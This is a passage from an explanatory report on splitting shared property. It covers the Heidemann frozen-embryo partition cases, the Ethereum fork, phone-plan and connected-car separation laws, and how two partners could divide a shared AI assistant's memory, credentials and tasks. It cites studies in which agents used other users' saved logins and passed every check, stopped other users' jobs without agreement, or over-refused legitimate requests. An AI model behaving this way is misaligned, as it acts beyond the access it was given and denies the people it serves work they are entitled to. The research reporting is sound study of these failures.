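All of these remedies require the owners to accept that one of them, or a stranger, will end up with the shared thing. Honeyhline and Jason Heidemann could not accept that for two frozen embryos.

The couple had a daughter through in vitro fertilization and left the two remaining embryos in storage at a clinic in Virginia. In their separation agreement of January 2018, they promised to share the storage costs equally and not to remove the embryos without a court order or a further agreement. Chemotherapy had made the wife infertile, and after the divorce she asked to use the embryos, but her ex-husband refused. A judge held in 2020 that it was too late to deal with the embryos as part of the divorce, so she sued for partition. She asked for both embryos or, failing that, for one.

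Virginia's partition statute lets a court sell "goods or chattels" (movable property) if it cannot divide them equally. In *Honeyhline Heidemann v. Jason Heidemann* (2023), Judge Richard Gardiner of Fairfax County Circuit Court ruled that the statute could cover embryos. He had earlier thought that it covered only goods on land that a court was partitioning. He changed his mind after tracing it to an 1819 law on dividing or selling enslaved people whose owner had died without a will. Virginia then classed enslaved people as personal property, so he concluded that the statute also covered property unconnected with land. He found no law against selling embryos, and noted that the couple had listed theirs under "Division of Personal Property" in their agreement. His ruling let the suit continue but did not award Honeyhline Heidemann anything.

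Another judge, Dontae Bugg, heard the trial in 2024 and reached the opposite conclusion in *Honeyhline Heidemann v. Jason Heidemann* (Fairfax County Circuit Court, 2025). He objected to relying on a slave law and thought the removal of slavery from the statute counted against partitioning embryos. The heading in the couple's agreement proved nothing, because the agreement gave its headings no legal effect.

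Bugg also found that none of the statute's remedies would work. He held that giving each former spouse one embryo would not be an equal division, because each embryo was unique and the clinic had graded them differently. The law called for an appraisal by a licensed real estate appraiser, who could not value an embryo. Honeyhline Heidemann suggested valuing the embryos at what it cost to create and store them. Bugg rejected this because the same round of treatment had produced two other embryos, and because the cost did not reflect how likely either disputed embryo was to become a child. A doctor testified that most specialists considered the sale of embryos unethical, and Bugg found no case in which an American court had ordered such a sale. He said he would dismiss the suit, and suggested that the legislature might want to fill the gap in the law.

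The judge's point about equality is the weakest part of the opinion. No two parcels of land are identical either, and courts correct for the difference with a payment called owelty. But owelty requires a price, and nobody could give him a credible one for the embryos; Jason Heidemann had testified that each was "priceless".

Even an equal division of the embryos would not have resolved the dispute. According to AP's *Judge finds frozen embryos are not divisible property*, Honeyhline Heidemann would have accepted a split of one embryo each. Her embryo might have given her a child, but that child would also have made her former husband a father against his will, which he was trying to prevent. When a court divides a farm, Daniel has no further stake in what Ruth does with her half, but partition cannot separate two people in this way if what one does with her part still changes the other's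 life.

The dismissal also favoured one side, because the embryos stayed in storage and the agreement still required either both former spouses' consent or a court order to move them. Bugg noted that, in divorce cases, Virginia courts disfavour a rule that keeps embryos frozen until both people agree, yet his decision left the Heidemanns in much the same position as that rule would have.

She might have done better to raise the matter during the divorce. In *Jessee v. Jessee*, an opinion published by the Virginia courts, both spouses agreed to treat their embryo as a type of property. The trial judge gave it to the wife and did not make her pay for it, because it had no market or practical replacement value. The husband appealed. The Fairfax County Circuit Court explains that the appeal court listed factors for judges to weigh, including why each person wants the embryo, whether the person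 seeking it could have biological children another way, and the burden on someone who does not want to become a parent. This test resembles allotment by need instead of price. Bugg thought he could not use it in a partition case like hers. Her lawyer told Courthouse News, in *Virginia judge* (2025), that they would consider an appeal once there was a final order.

### When both sides can keep everything

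If Ruth and Daniel's mother had left them ten thousand digital photographs, they would not need a judge to divide the collection, because each could have a full copy for the price of a memory stick.

Programmers do something similar when they disagree about a shared project. If the licence allows it, one group can copy the code and develop it separately, which is called a fork. Nobody has to buy anyone out, and the original remains intact.

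Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers each store and update. It split in 2016. That June, someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and drained about 3.6 million ether, the network's currency. Many users wanted to reverse the theft, but others thought nobody should be able to rewrite the ledger, even to undo a theft. On July 20, most of the network adopted new software that moved the stolen ether to where the investors could withdraw it. A minority kept the old rules, under which the theft was not reversed.

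Both groups kept the full history up to the split. Someone who owned 100 ether before the split had 100 on each ledger afterward. Each group also got the rule it wanted, which no vote on a single ledger could have achieved.

But the two ledgers could not both be Ethereum. The majority's ledger kept the name and had the support of the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit behind much of the project's development. The other became Ethereum Classic. Exchanges had to decide whether to list the second currency, and programmers had to choose which ledger to work on. The split doubled the number of coins people held without doubling the number of buyers. Ether on the majority's ledger has sold for much more ever since.

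The copies also interfered with each other at first. Both ledgers accepted the same digital signatures, so someone could take a user's payment on one ledger and repeat it on the other. Even after the networks had separated, users had to take extra steps to keep their holdings apart.

### Leaving a shared phone plan

Many shared digital things are not co-owned. An account is a contract with a provider, and often only one person has signed it. If a husband holds the contract for a family phone plan, his wife may have used her number for fifteen years and still have no right to it against the phone company. She cannot sue for partition because she has no share to divide. He may be able to cancel her line or see whom she calls.

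This can be dangerous if he is abusive. She could get a new phone elsewhere, but she might lose the number that her employer, bank and children's school use to reach her. Congress addressed the problem in the Safe Connections Act of 2022, and the Federal Communications Commission's rules on separating lines took effect in 2024.

The Act covers adults who have experienced domestic violence, stalking, sexual assault, trafficking or similar crimes, and adults who care for someone who has. A survivor can support her request with a police report, a protective order or a signed statement from a professional such as a doctor or social worker. The Act does not require a conviction. After a complete request, the provider has two business days to take her line off the shared plan, along with the lines of anyone in her care. If she wants to keep the plan, she can have the abuser's line removed instead.

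The provider cannot charge her a fee for this or require the account holder's permission. She can keep her number and take it to another company. She is responsible for the monthly bill from the transfer date, but she does not have to take over payments for the phone itself unless she bought it or chooses to keep it.

The account holder may still find out. If the survivor is not the account holder, the provider must tell her the date on which it plans to give him formal notice, so she has a chance to get somewhere safe first. In the English law on severance, notice to the other owner is what makes the severance take effect. Here the separation does not depend on telling the account holder, and warning him early could put the survivor at risk.

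Daniel can leave his co-ownership through partition without giving a reason, while someone who wants to leave a phone plan under the Act has to show evidence of abuse. Two friends who had simply fallen out would have to rely on the provider's ordinary terms. The Act also covers only the phone line, so a survivor whose abuser knows her email password or can see her cloud storage has to deal with those accounts separately.

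### Cars and homes with an app

A car can create a similar problem. Many new models let the owner find, unlock or start the car with a phone app. If a woman's former partner set up the account, he may still be able to follow the car's location on his phone after she drives away, even though the car is legally hers.

California's Senate Bill 1394, passed in 2024, lets a driver who can show a legal right to the car ask the manufacturer to end another person's remote access. The manufacturer has two business days to do it. Senate Bill 50, from 2025, sets up a similar process for other connected devices, which can include home cameras, locks and thermostats.

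These laws remove a person's access without determining who owns the car or the house. If both members of a couple have a claim to the car, a court or an agreement has to settle ownership before the manufacturer removes anyone's access. Otherwise, a manufacturer that acted on an unsupported request could help an abuser lock out the person trying to leave.

### What copying can settle

Economists call something rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. A digital photograph is not rival, so Ruth and Daniel can stop competing for their mother's photographs by copying them. But only one of them at a time can have the rocking chair, because it is rival. Phone numbers, cars and the name "Ethereum" are also rival.

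A single account can contain some things that can be copied and others that cannot be divided. Suppose the siblings' mother ran a popular cooking website. Each sibling could keep a copy of every recipe and photograph, but only one could use the web address, and the site's readers would probably go wherever it led. The siblings might need to copy the recipes and give the address to one of them, who would pay the others for it.

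Copying also does not help when one owner objects to what the other would do with a copy. If their mother had left a diary that Daniel wanted to publish and Ruth wanted to keep private, giving each of them a copy would let Daniel publish it. Ruth would need a promise from him, or a court order, limiting how he could use his copy.

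## What would be divided if two people split a shared AI system?

Nora and Sam run a catering company as equal partners. For two years they have shared one AI assistant, which keeps notes about their work, sends email, books payments and runs scheduled tasks such as the Monday fish order. Either can instruct it and neither can overrule the other, so they are co-principals, people with equal authority over the same AI system. They now want to run separate businesses.

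Like the mother's cooking website, the assistant includes some things that both of them could copy and others that only one of them can hold. It also keeps working while they negotiate, and will order fish four more times if they spend a month arguing over who gets what.

### The parts of the assistant

| Part | Can both have a copy? | Can one partner take it? | Can they delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
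| Underlying model | No, but both can pay to use it | No | No |
| Custom training | Only if the provider allows it | Usually whoever keeps the account | Yes, by returning to the standard model |
| Standing instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation history | Yes, but it may contain confidences | Yes | Yes |
| Memory | Yes, with the same risk | Yes, entry by entry | Yes, entry by entry |
| Credentials | Unsafe | Yes, the owner of each login | Yes, by revoking them |
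| Spending authority | Unsafe | Yes | Yes |
| Unfinished tasks | No, because they would run twice | Yes | Yes, by cancelling them |
| Email address and name | No | Yes | Yes, by retiring them |

The underlying model is the large language model that generates the assistant's replies. It usually belongs to a provider such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) or Anthropic (Claude), so the partners can't divide it. Custom training is further training on the company's own material, such as two years of quotes and emails. Standing instructions apply to every conversation. Credentials are the passwords and access keys that let the assistant log in to other services.

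Copying text does little harm unless the text is confidential, but copying a task or a permission multiplies its effects. If both partners kept the Monday task, the fishmonger would receive two orders. If the partners copied the assistant along with its permission to spend $2,000 a month, the two copies could spend $4,000 a month from the same bank account.

### How shared memory works

Telling an assistant something does not normally change its model. Separate software writes and saves a note. When someone makes a later request, the software looks for relevant notes and adds them to the text it sends to the model. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each note records a lesson, the situation where it applies, who may read it and where it came from. The software turns each situation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists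 for texts with similar meanings. It does the same with the new request and retrieves the notes whose embeddings are closest. If all the notes are in one store, Nora's question about a fish supplier could bring up something Sam said about that supplier in private.

To split the notes by person, the partners need a record of who said what, which they may not have. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models through interfaces that had no separate roles for different users, so they had to put everyone's messages into a single user role and write the names into the text.

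*Collaborative Memory* (2025), by Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, describes a design from the consulting firm Accenture that keeps better records. Each entry carries a permanent record of when the software created it, which user contributed it, and which AI agents and data sources it came from. The software keeps private and shared entries apart, and it checks current permissions before showing an entry, so an assistant that lost access to Nora's calendar would also lose access to the notes drawn from it.

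### Whose memories are they?

Suppose Nora and Sam do have such a record. They could sort their entries into four groups.

| Source | Example | Who should keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | She is having surgery in April | Nora |
| Sam | He is behind on his mortgage | Sam |
| Both | The oven at the village hall takes 40 minutes to heat | Both |
| Inferred from both | The company can cater only two weddings in April, because of Nora's surgery and Sam's van repairs | Neither, in this form |

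The source of an entry does not always settle who should keep it. If Nora had told the assistant about Sam's mortgage, the entry would have come from her but would still contain his private information. For each entry, Wang and colleagues identify the people it could help and the people who could see it without exposing something private. Only people in both groups may read it. Under this rule, both partners could keep a warning about the village hall's oven, while the mortgage entry would stay with Sam.

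If each partner received a full copy of the memory, Sam would learn about Nora's surgery and she would learn about his debts. Deleting the reason from the April entry would help, but Sam might still wonder why they had lost so many bookings to van repairs. In this case they could safely delete the whole entry, because it describes their joint capacity, which neither will have alone.

Copied entries can cause mistakes even when they contain nothing private. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied what happens when one user's harmless habits enter a shared memory. In one example, a user tells the assistant that "last year" means the past 12 months. Another user later asks about last year, meaning the calendar year, and gets the wrong count. Such habits spoiled later answers in 57 to 71 percent of tests. These figures don't estimate everyday error rates, because the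 researchers chose later tasks related to the earlier habit and used GPT-4o, an older model. But the study shows why Nora should not inherit Sam's rule that a quote leaves out tax.

The opposite approach is to delete every entry that came from both partners. This would protect their confidences, but they would lose the entries about the oven, the clients' allergies and the supplier who always delivers late. Wang and colleagues' results give some idea of the effect. When each user kept a separate memory, agents completed about 9 percentage points more tasks than they did with no memory. When the software also shared suitable entries between users, the gain rose to about 16 points. Their users were simulated and many of the tasks involved programming, so the effect on a caterer might be larger or smaller.

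*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that software for teams of AI agents usually handles memory crudely, either sharing everything or isolating each agent's memory. Rewriting entries is a third option. Yang, Li and colleagues had a model remove personal habits from each interaction before it was stored. In a shared chat workspace, this cut the rate of spoiled answers from 57 to 6 percent. In one hospital database, the rate fell only from 71 to 33 percent, because the memory there contained code as well as conversation. Nora and Sam could probably rewrite a note about a client easily, but they would need to check any spreadsheet formula the assistant had built around Sam's pricing.

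### Passwords in the memory

The most dangerous entries to copy are credentials. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 763 past logins from 99 simulated users into one store. When the software retrieved five notes for a task, those notes included another user's credential for 84.7 percent of the apps the task required. Of the versions of the store the researchers tried, only the one separated by user eliminated the problem.

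The agents rarely used the wrong credential in this first test. The researchers then removed the user's own login for one app and left someone else's valid but unnamed login in its place. Each of the seven models used that login in at least 28 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in up to 15 runs. For one model, restoring the user's own login alongside the wrong one cut misuse from 31 runs to one.

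A careless split could easily create the second situation. Suppose the company has always ordered fish through an account in Sam's name. If Nora copies the whole memory, her assistant will have his login but not one of her own, so it may charge its next order to him, and the order would look successful to her. In one of the researchers' runs, an agent bought earbuds with another person's saved card and passed every official check.

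Naming the owner beside each credential reduced the number of runs with misuse from 92 to one, out of 305 matched runs, but much of the misuse returned when the label named the wrong owner. Labels are therefore a useful precaution while two people share an assistant. Once the two separate, they should change the passwords instead of relying on labels.

### Removing one partner from a trained model

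If Nora and Sam paid for custom training on their emails, deleting Sam's emails afterwards would not undo the training. Training adjusts a model's weights, the many numbers that determine what it produces. Each email may have changed many weights, and many emails may have changed the same weight, so no part of the model contains only Sam's contribution.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets out the strictest standard, exact unlearning. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce slightly different models. Exact unlearning requires the possible models, and their probabilities, to be the same as if someone had trained the model from scratch without the deleted data.

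The obvious way to meet this standard is to retrain. Retraining a large model would be extremely expensive for a provider, but Nora could discard the custom training, go back to the provider's standard model and train it again without Sam's emails. She could do this only if she had kept the training material and could tell which emails were his.

Most cheaper methods adjust the existing model. They try to minimise a total of this kind:

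*a* × (what remains of Sam's data) + *b* × (errors on the data Nora keeps) + *c* × (change from the original model)

The letters set how much each goal matters. One method reduces the first term by making the model worse at predicting Sam's emails. If *a* is too large, the model may also get worse at writing Nora's quotes, and if it is too small, some of Sam's information may remain in the model.

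A model may also stop repeating the information but still contain it. *SoK* (2025), a review, therefore separates methods that aim to remove information from those that aim to suppress it. Another review, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), concludes that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness. Xu and colleagues add that testing only the model cannot show that the information has left the whole system. For example, a summary of Sam's emails might survive in the assistant's memory, and Nora might later use it for more training.

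Even perfect unlearning would not remove everything Sam said. If he mentioned his mortgage in an email and Nora quoted him in her reply, the fact would be in her data too. Unlearning his email would leave the influence of hers, so the partners would still have to sort the contents of each email.

Keeping private material out of training is much easier than removing it from a model afterward. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on content from ChatGPT Business workspaces, according to its *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*. For personal accounts, it may train on chats and remembered information unless the user turns this off. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training models, according to its *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. If Nora moved the company's whole history into Gemini, Google's assistant, she could create a new unlearning problem.

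### Three ways to split it

Nora and Sam could keep one account with a separate memory for each of them. They could open separate accounts and move selected material into them. Or they could create two full instances (running copies of the assistant), each with its own instructions, memory and permissions.

| | Separate memories | Separate accounts | Two full instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each partner starts with | Their own entries and any shared ones | What they choose to move | Everything they have not removed |
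| Who controls access | Whoever controls the account | Each partner | Each partner |
| Main risk | Leaks, or one partner shutting out the other | Losing useful knowledge | Copying confidences, passwords and tasks |

Separate memories are the quickest to set up, but they work only if the software reliably keeps them apart. *AIM* (2026) proposes a system in which a model labels each memory private or shared, and the search index blocks other users from the private ones. This is stronger than asking the assistant to be discreet, but it depends on correct labels. If the model marked Nora's surgery as shared, Sam's requests could retrieve it.

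Some software does not enforce the labels. *Cross-agent memory sharing*, documentation from the database company Neo4j, warns that storing a user's name with an entry does not automatically limit who can read it. Neo4j tells developers to check permissions before they search the memory.

An assistant that can read both partners' secrets may also reveal them. *GateMem* (2026) tests this in simulated hospitals, offices, schools and homes. In the office tests, GPT-5.4 received the full history and answered about 90 percent of legitimate requests correctly, but it failed 34 percent of the tests on protecting restricted information. When the software first selected relevant notes and added the access rules, failures fell to 20 percent, but correct answers fell to 76 percent. Newer models may do better, but Nora and Sam have little reason to accept this risk if they no longer need to share an assistant.

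Two full instances preserve the most knowledge, and they may be easy to create for a company that runs its own software. Of the three options, this is the closest to a software fork. But the partners must remove private entries, credentials and scheduled tasks before either copy starts running.

A shared AI system could be easier to split if it saved less. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a workspace that keeps instructions, settings and finished work but never conversations. Partners could copy such a workspace with less fear of exposing an old remark, although the instructions or finished work could still contain confidential information.

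Separate accounts are probably the best choice for Nora and Sam. They would have to move the useful entries themselves, but neither would need the other's permission afterwards.

### What current products allow

Providers make it easier for one person to change services than for two people to separate. Each account in a ChatGPT Business workspace has its own memories, which users cannot transfer to another member. A person who joins a workspace can merge a personal account into it, but the merge is irreversible and moves all their conversations and memories. If Sam had done this when the partnership began, his personal history would now be in the company's workspace.

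The workspace's owner can also destroy other members' data. Turning memory off for the whole workspace deletes their saved memories, and permanently deleting the workspace destroys everyone's conversations as well. An angry partner who owned the workspace could destroy these shared records in a minute, much as some Tudor co-owners stripped shared land by felling all the trees.

When OpenAI launched group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, they neither used nor created personal memories (Tech Edition, 2025), so a group could talk to ChatGPT without bringing in each member's private history. Nobody has been able to create or join a group chat since July 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Existing members can still read the old messages and request an export.

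OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also describes project-only memory, which lets chats inside a project refer to one another but not to chats outside it. Two projects could keep Nora's and Sam's work apart during a transition, but if they share a login, either can open both projects.

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains how to move memories from another assistant to Claude. The user asks the old assistant to list everything it has stored, then pastes the answer into Claude, which turns it into individual entries. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not always incorporate the imported memories. Claude may also leave out personal details unrelated to work.

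The suggested request is risky for a shared account because it asks for every memory "about me", with no omissions. If Nora and Sam use one login, the software may be unable to tell reliably which of them "me" is. Nora could accidentally paste details of Sam's mortgage into her new account. Anthropic says users can edit the request to leave out sensitive information, and Nora should do so.

Deletion takes several steps too. In ChatGPT, deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory leaves the conversation in place. To erase the information, the user has to delete both, along with any copies in files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces later references to something but does not delete the original, so it would not be enough if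 Sam wanted a confidence erased.

### The right to take your data elsewhere

In the European Union, Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can help, because it lets a person obtain the personal data they have provided to an organisation, in a format that a computer can read, and take it to another organisation. The first organisation must send the data directly to the second if the person asks and this is technically feasible. The right covers automated processing that relies on the person's consent or on a contract with them.

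Under Article 20, using this right must also not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. Nora could ask for the messages in which she described her surgery, but the right would not entitle her to everything Sam wrote in the same account. A joint conversation is harder to separate, because removing his messages may make hers impossible to follow. European regulators' guidance from 2017 excludes conclusions an organisation inferred from the data, so the entry about weddings in April would probably fall outside the right.

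The right belongs to individuals and covers personal data, so the company cannot use it to claim its recipes or suppliers' prices. In a business account, the company may be responsible for the personal data in the memory. Nora would then make her request to a business that Sam half controls. Taking a copy does not delete the original, and the GDPR has a separate right to erasure with its own conditions.

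### A procedure for splitting the assistant

The following procedure was devised for this report and is not an established method. It assumes that Nora and Sam have agreed to separate and are willing to cooperate.

1. **Pause.** They stop the scheduled tasks, payments and automatic emails, and agree that neither will delete anything yet. They ask someone they both trust, perhaps their accountant, to hold a backup. If they have a wedding to cater on Saturday, they handle it by hand.

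2. **Inventory.** They list every part in the first table, including connected apps, saved payment cards and files that the assistant has made from its memory. They also write down whose name is on each account and which promises to clients are still outstanding.

3. **Allocate.** Each partner sorts the entries they supplied about themselves, so that neither has to read the other's confidences. The person holding the backup sorts the inferences, the entries with no clear source and anything that one partner said about the other. That person can rewrite an entry or delete it. The partners assign each client and unfinished task to one of them. One takes the email address, pays the other for it and forwards any messages meant for them. If both want the address, they can set the price with sealed bids, as for the rocking chair.

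4. **Copy.** Each partner moves their own entries and the suitable joint ones into a new account, with the training setting turned off. They do not copy passwords, payment permissions or scheduled tasks. Each of them checks that the new assistant has the information they need before anyone deletes the old version.

5. **Revoke access.** They change every password, cancel the old access keys and disconnect the apps. Doing this after copying means that neither loses access to records they still need. They then delete the old memories and the conversations behind them, and retrain or discard any custom model. Only after this does each partner restart the tasks they have taken over, using new credentials and a new spending limit.

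6. **Verify.** They try the old passwords and check that each task runs only once. The person holding the backup asks each assistant about the other partner's confidences. Some questions should need only a yes or no, because *GateMem* found that these could get an assistant to confirm information it was supposed to have forgotten. They repeat the checks after 30 days, when OpenAI's logs of deleted memories should have expired, and then destroy the backup.

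## Which disagreements does splitting an AI system settle?

Suppose Nora and Sam decide to stay in business together after all, but with an assistant each. Nora can now have the long, detailed replies she likes, and Sam can have short ones. But the company still has one bank account with $10,000 in it, which Nora wants to spend on an oven and Sam wants to put towards a van. Instead of one assistant receiving both instructions, there are now two assistants that can each try to spend the same money.

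The disagreement over reply length is about service, meaning how the assistant should treat the person using it. Separate instances can settle it because Nora's choice no longer affects Sam. The disagreement over the oven and the van is about a shared object outside the assistant. Splitting the assistant doesn't divide that object, so the dispute continues between two systems instead of within one.

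To tell them apart, the partners can ask whether Sam would still object if Nora's assistant did exactly what she wanted.

| Disagreement | Would Sam still object? | Does a split settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Long or short replies | No | Yes |
| Whether the assistant should remember Nora's remarks about her health | No | Yes |
| Whether it should check with her before sending an email | Only if the email commits the company | Partly |
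| What price to quote a client they share | Yes | No |
| An oven or a van | Yes | No |
| Whether Nora may publish a recipe that Sam gave the assistant in confidence | Yes | No |

Some disagreements about service can be settled without a split, because one assistant could keep different settings for each partner. People differ on whether that is enough. In interviews for *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025), some participants wanted their own agent, saying that each person knows best what help they need. Others treated the agents as shared, though one of them wanted the option of a personal agent if the shared ones turned out badly.

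### How well does one assistant serve two people?

In their study of assistants with several users, Yang and colleagues describe the assistant's task as choosing the action with the highest total of this kind:

*w*₁ × (value to Nora) + *w*₂ × (value to Sam)

Someone sets each weight *w* in advance. Two sets of rules limit the assistant's choice. The precedence rules forbid it from satisfying a person's request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone with more authority. The access rules allow it to reveal private information only to people with permission to see it.

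Nora and Sam have equal authority, so their weights are equal and neither takes precedence. Suppose the oven is worth 8 points to Nora and 2 to Sam, while the van is worth 2 to her and 8 to him. Both choices total 10, so the formula gives no answer. Nora could make the oven win by claiming it was worth 9 to her, so she has the same reason to exaggerate as Ruth had with the farm. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the weights and values themselves. They tested whether models follow stated rules and left the harder task of weighing people's competing wishes to later research.

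In their first test, up to ten users with different ranks gave one assistant instructions. For example, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asked to continue it. The researchers measured what share of the valid requirements each model met when the users agreed and when they conflicted. With conflict, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 94.2 to 86.8 percent and GLM-5.3's fell from 94.2 to 91.2 percent. The score of Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, fell from 86 to 62 percent.

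A model could resolve these conflicts by checking who ranked higher, but it could not do that for Nora and Sam. It might still favour whichever partner sounded more senior. When the researchers gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and told the models to ignore the titles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about seven points lower. Three other models showed no clear change.

The second test asked models to give a restricted document to authorised users and refuse everyone else. GPT-5.6 Sol had a privacy score of 99.9 percent but served only 60.4 percent of authorised users correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 served 84.1 percent correctly, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth, and partners who share an assistant for two years would have far more than ten rounds.

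Only the third test gave users equal weight. The model had to find a meeting time that suited everyone required to attend. GLM-5.3 did best, succeeding in 80.1 percent of cases. But a scheduling problem can have an answer that suits everyone, unlike a dispute over whether to spend $10,000 on an oven or on most of the price of a van.

Yang and colleagues also reran the meetings with one organiser who had everybody's calendar and did all the talking. Four models succeeded 15 to 32 percentage points more often, so keeping track of several people is a large part of the difficulty. This supports splitting less than it seems to, because the organiser had all the information in one place, whereas two separate assistants would divide it between them.

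Showing a model only one person's request did not reliably help either. In the conflicting cases, it raised scores by 5.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 points for Qwen3-30B, left GPT-5.2 about the same and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 7 points. All these tests used invented users and organisations, and the reruns covered only four models, none recent. The results suggest that a shared assistant will make mistakes, but do not show how often it would fail two equal partners.

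### Two assistants and one bank account

No published experiment seems to have split a working shared assistant and compared its users before and after. The closest is *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which compared one assistant serving everybody with a team in which each person had their own. The users had different goals but drew on the same resource. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when the team's assistants could message one another.

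| Shared resource | Measure | One assistant for everyone | One assistant each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In a fourth setting, people placed a group food order or booked a trip together, and one of them made a special request. The single assistant honoured it about twice as often as the team did, partly because the team's messages often arrived too late. The request nearly always reached the assistant that completed the order, but that assistant had it before committing in only 47 to 67 percent of runs.

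When assistants shared the computing budget, some also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement. Those running on GPT and Qwen models did so about four to seven times per run, those on Claude Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and those on Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, but that would do little for the person whose job was stopped.

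These results are a warning to Nora and Sam, but the teams had at least four users and sometimes dozens. With the computing budget, the teams' shortfall was clearest at eight and sixteen users, and a pair might coordinate better. The researchers also scored the group's outcome, so Nora could do better with her own assistant even if she and Sam together did worse.

Better rules closed much of the gap. In the clinic, adding three instructions, such as to book the patient before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 team to 95.3 percent, well above the single assistant. For group orders, the researchers retried failed runs with checkout blocked until the assistant had read its messages. This rescued 73 percent of the Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 percent when they retried without the block. The partners could similarly bar each assistant from paying from the company account until it has read every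 message from the other.

Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, propose a fuller set of rules for agents that answer to different people. MPAC stands for Multi-Principal Agent Coordination Protocol. In the stricter of its two modes, the oven and the van would go through these steps:

1. Each assistant announces what it plans to do and which shared things it will touch, here the bank account.
2. A program called the coordinator notices the overlap and sends both assistants a conflict report.
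3. Each assistant accepts the report or disputes it and gives reasons.
4. If they cannot agree, either can refer the dispute to an arbiter, who may be a person.
5. If nobody resolves it before a deadline, the coordinator freezes the disputed item and rejects any new action that affects it.

In one demonstration, a Claude agent planned to fix a security fault while another, working for a different engineer, planned to reorganise some of the same files. Both concluded that the security fix should go first. The coordinator later rejected the second agent's changes because they were based on the old files, and the agent redid its work on the new version. The disagreement was about order, and both engineers got what they wanted. If Nora and Sam have no arbiter they both accept, MPAC can stop either from spending the $10,000 but cannot settle what they should buy.

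Qian and colleagues also timed three agents reviewing connected pieces of code. Working one after another, with people passing messages between them, the agents took 131.8 seconds. With MPAC they took 27.4 seconds, and the time lost to waiting and rework fell from 68.7 seconds to 3.0. But the agents worked in parallel only in the MPAC run, and working in parallel would have saved time under any protocol. Qian and colleagues ran the comparison once and say it does not establish a general rate.

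MPAC also relies on a coordinator that behaves properly, so the partners would have to decide who runs it. If Sam's assistant has the bank password, it may be able to pay for the van without telling the coordinator. A bank rule requiring both partners to approve large payments would be safer than relying on the assistants to follow the protocol.

### Whose side is the assistant on?

After a split, each assistant serves one person and may have to bargain with the other assistant. Suppose Nora would pay up to $2,000 for the company's email address but hopes to get it for less. Her assistant should not tell Sam's assistant her limit.

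Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, built 75 test situations in which an agent acts for one person while another party questions or pressures it. They count six types of failure:

- revealing a private fact, such as the lowest price a seller would take;
- giving way under pressure;
- hinting that the person is desperate or flexible;
- putting a secret or concession into an email or advertisement;
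- exposing a third person's confidences;
- refusing a reasonable request from the person it serves.

The last type matters because an agent that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Li and Shi compared 13 models on 36 of the situations. Nine failed in fewer than 20 percent of runs, and one failed in 46 percent. The other three, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 54 to 75 percent, almost always because they refused too much. For example, such a model might keep Nora's limit secret from Sam but also refuse to summarise her own notes for her.

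Instructions helped some models. Qwen3-32B failed in 25 percent of runs without special instructions and in 12 percent with seven loyalty rules. But the rules also made agents mistake the person they served for an opponent in 9 of 12 runs designed to provoke that error. Labeling each message with its sender cut this to three. None of the methods that Li and Shi tried produced an agent with both few leaks and few refusals. They think this trade-off is built into the task, though newer models or other training methods could avoid it. The opponents in their tests were AI models following a script, and a former business partner who knows Nora well might be harder to resist.

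An assistant can also give up too much when the other side threatens to leave. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) had models divide food, water and firewood with a teammate, aiming for the highest combined value to both sides. Leading models always found the best split when they worked alone and knew what both sides needed. They found it in 84 percent of runs with an ordinary teammate, but in only 14 percent with one who used guilt and threatened to walk away. The loss can be small, as when Claude Opus 5.5 accepted a split worth 37 points after proposing one worth 39. But the finding matters for any right to leave, because that right makes Sam's threat to walk away more credible.

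### What separation can give up

A single assistant can sometimes offer two people a deal that each prefers to an equal division. An assistant is efficient if no other plan would improve one person's prospects, by that person's own estimate, without worsening the other's. The economist John Harsanyi showed that an efficient assistant can give each person's interests a fixed weight if both people have the same beliefs about what will happen. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, found that fixed weights are not enough when their beliefs differ.

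*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a cake. In a version with Nora and Sam, each values the whole cake at 30 points, half at 20 and none at zero. Neither cares what colour it is, but Nora is 90 percent sure it will be red and Sam is 90 percent sure it will be green. They can tell their assistant to cut the cake in half, or to give all of it to whoever was right about the colour.

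| Instruction | What Nora expects | What Sam expects | What they actually get in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the cake in half | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Give it all to whoever was right | 27 | 27 | 30 |

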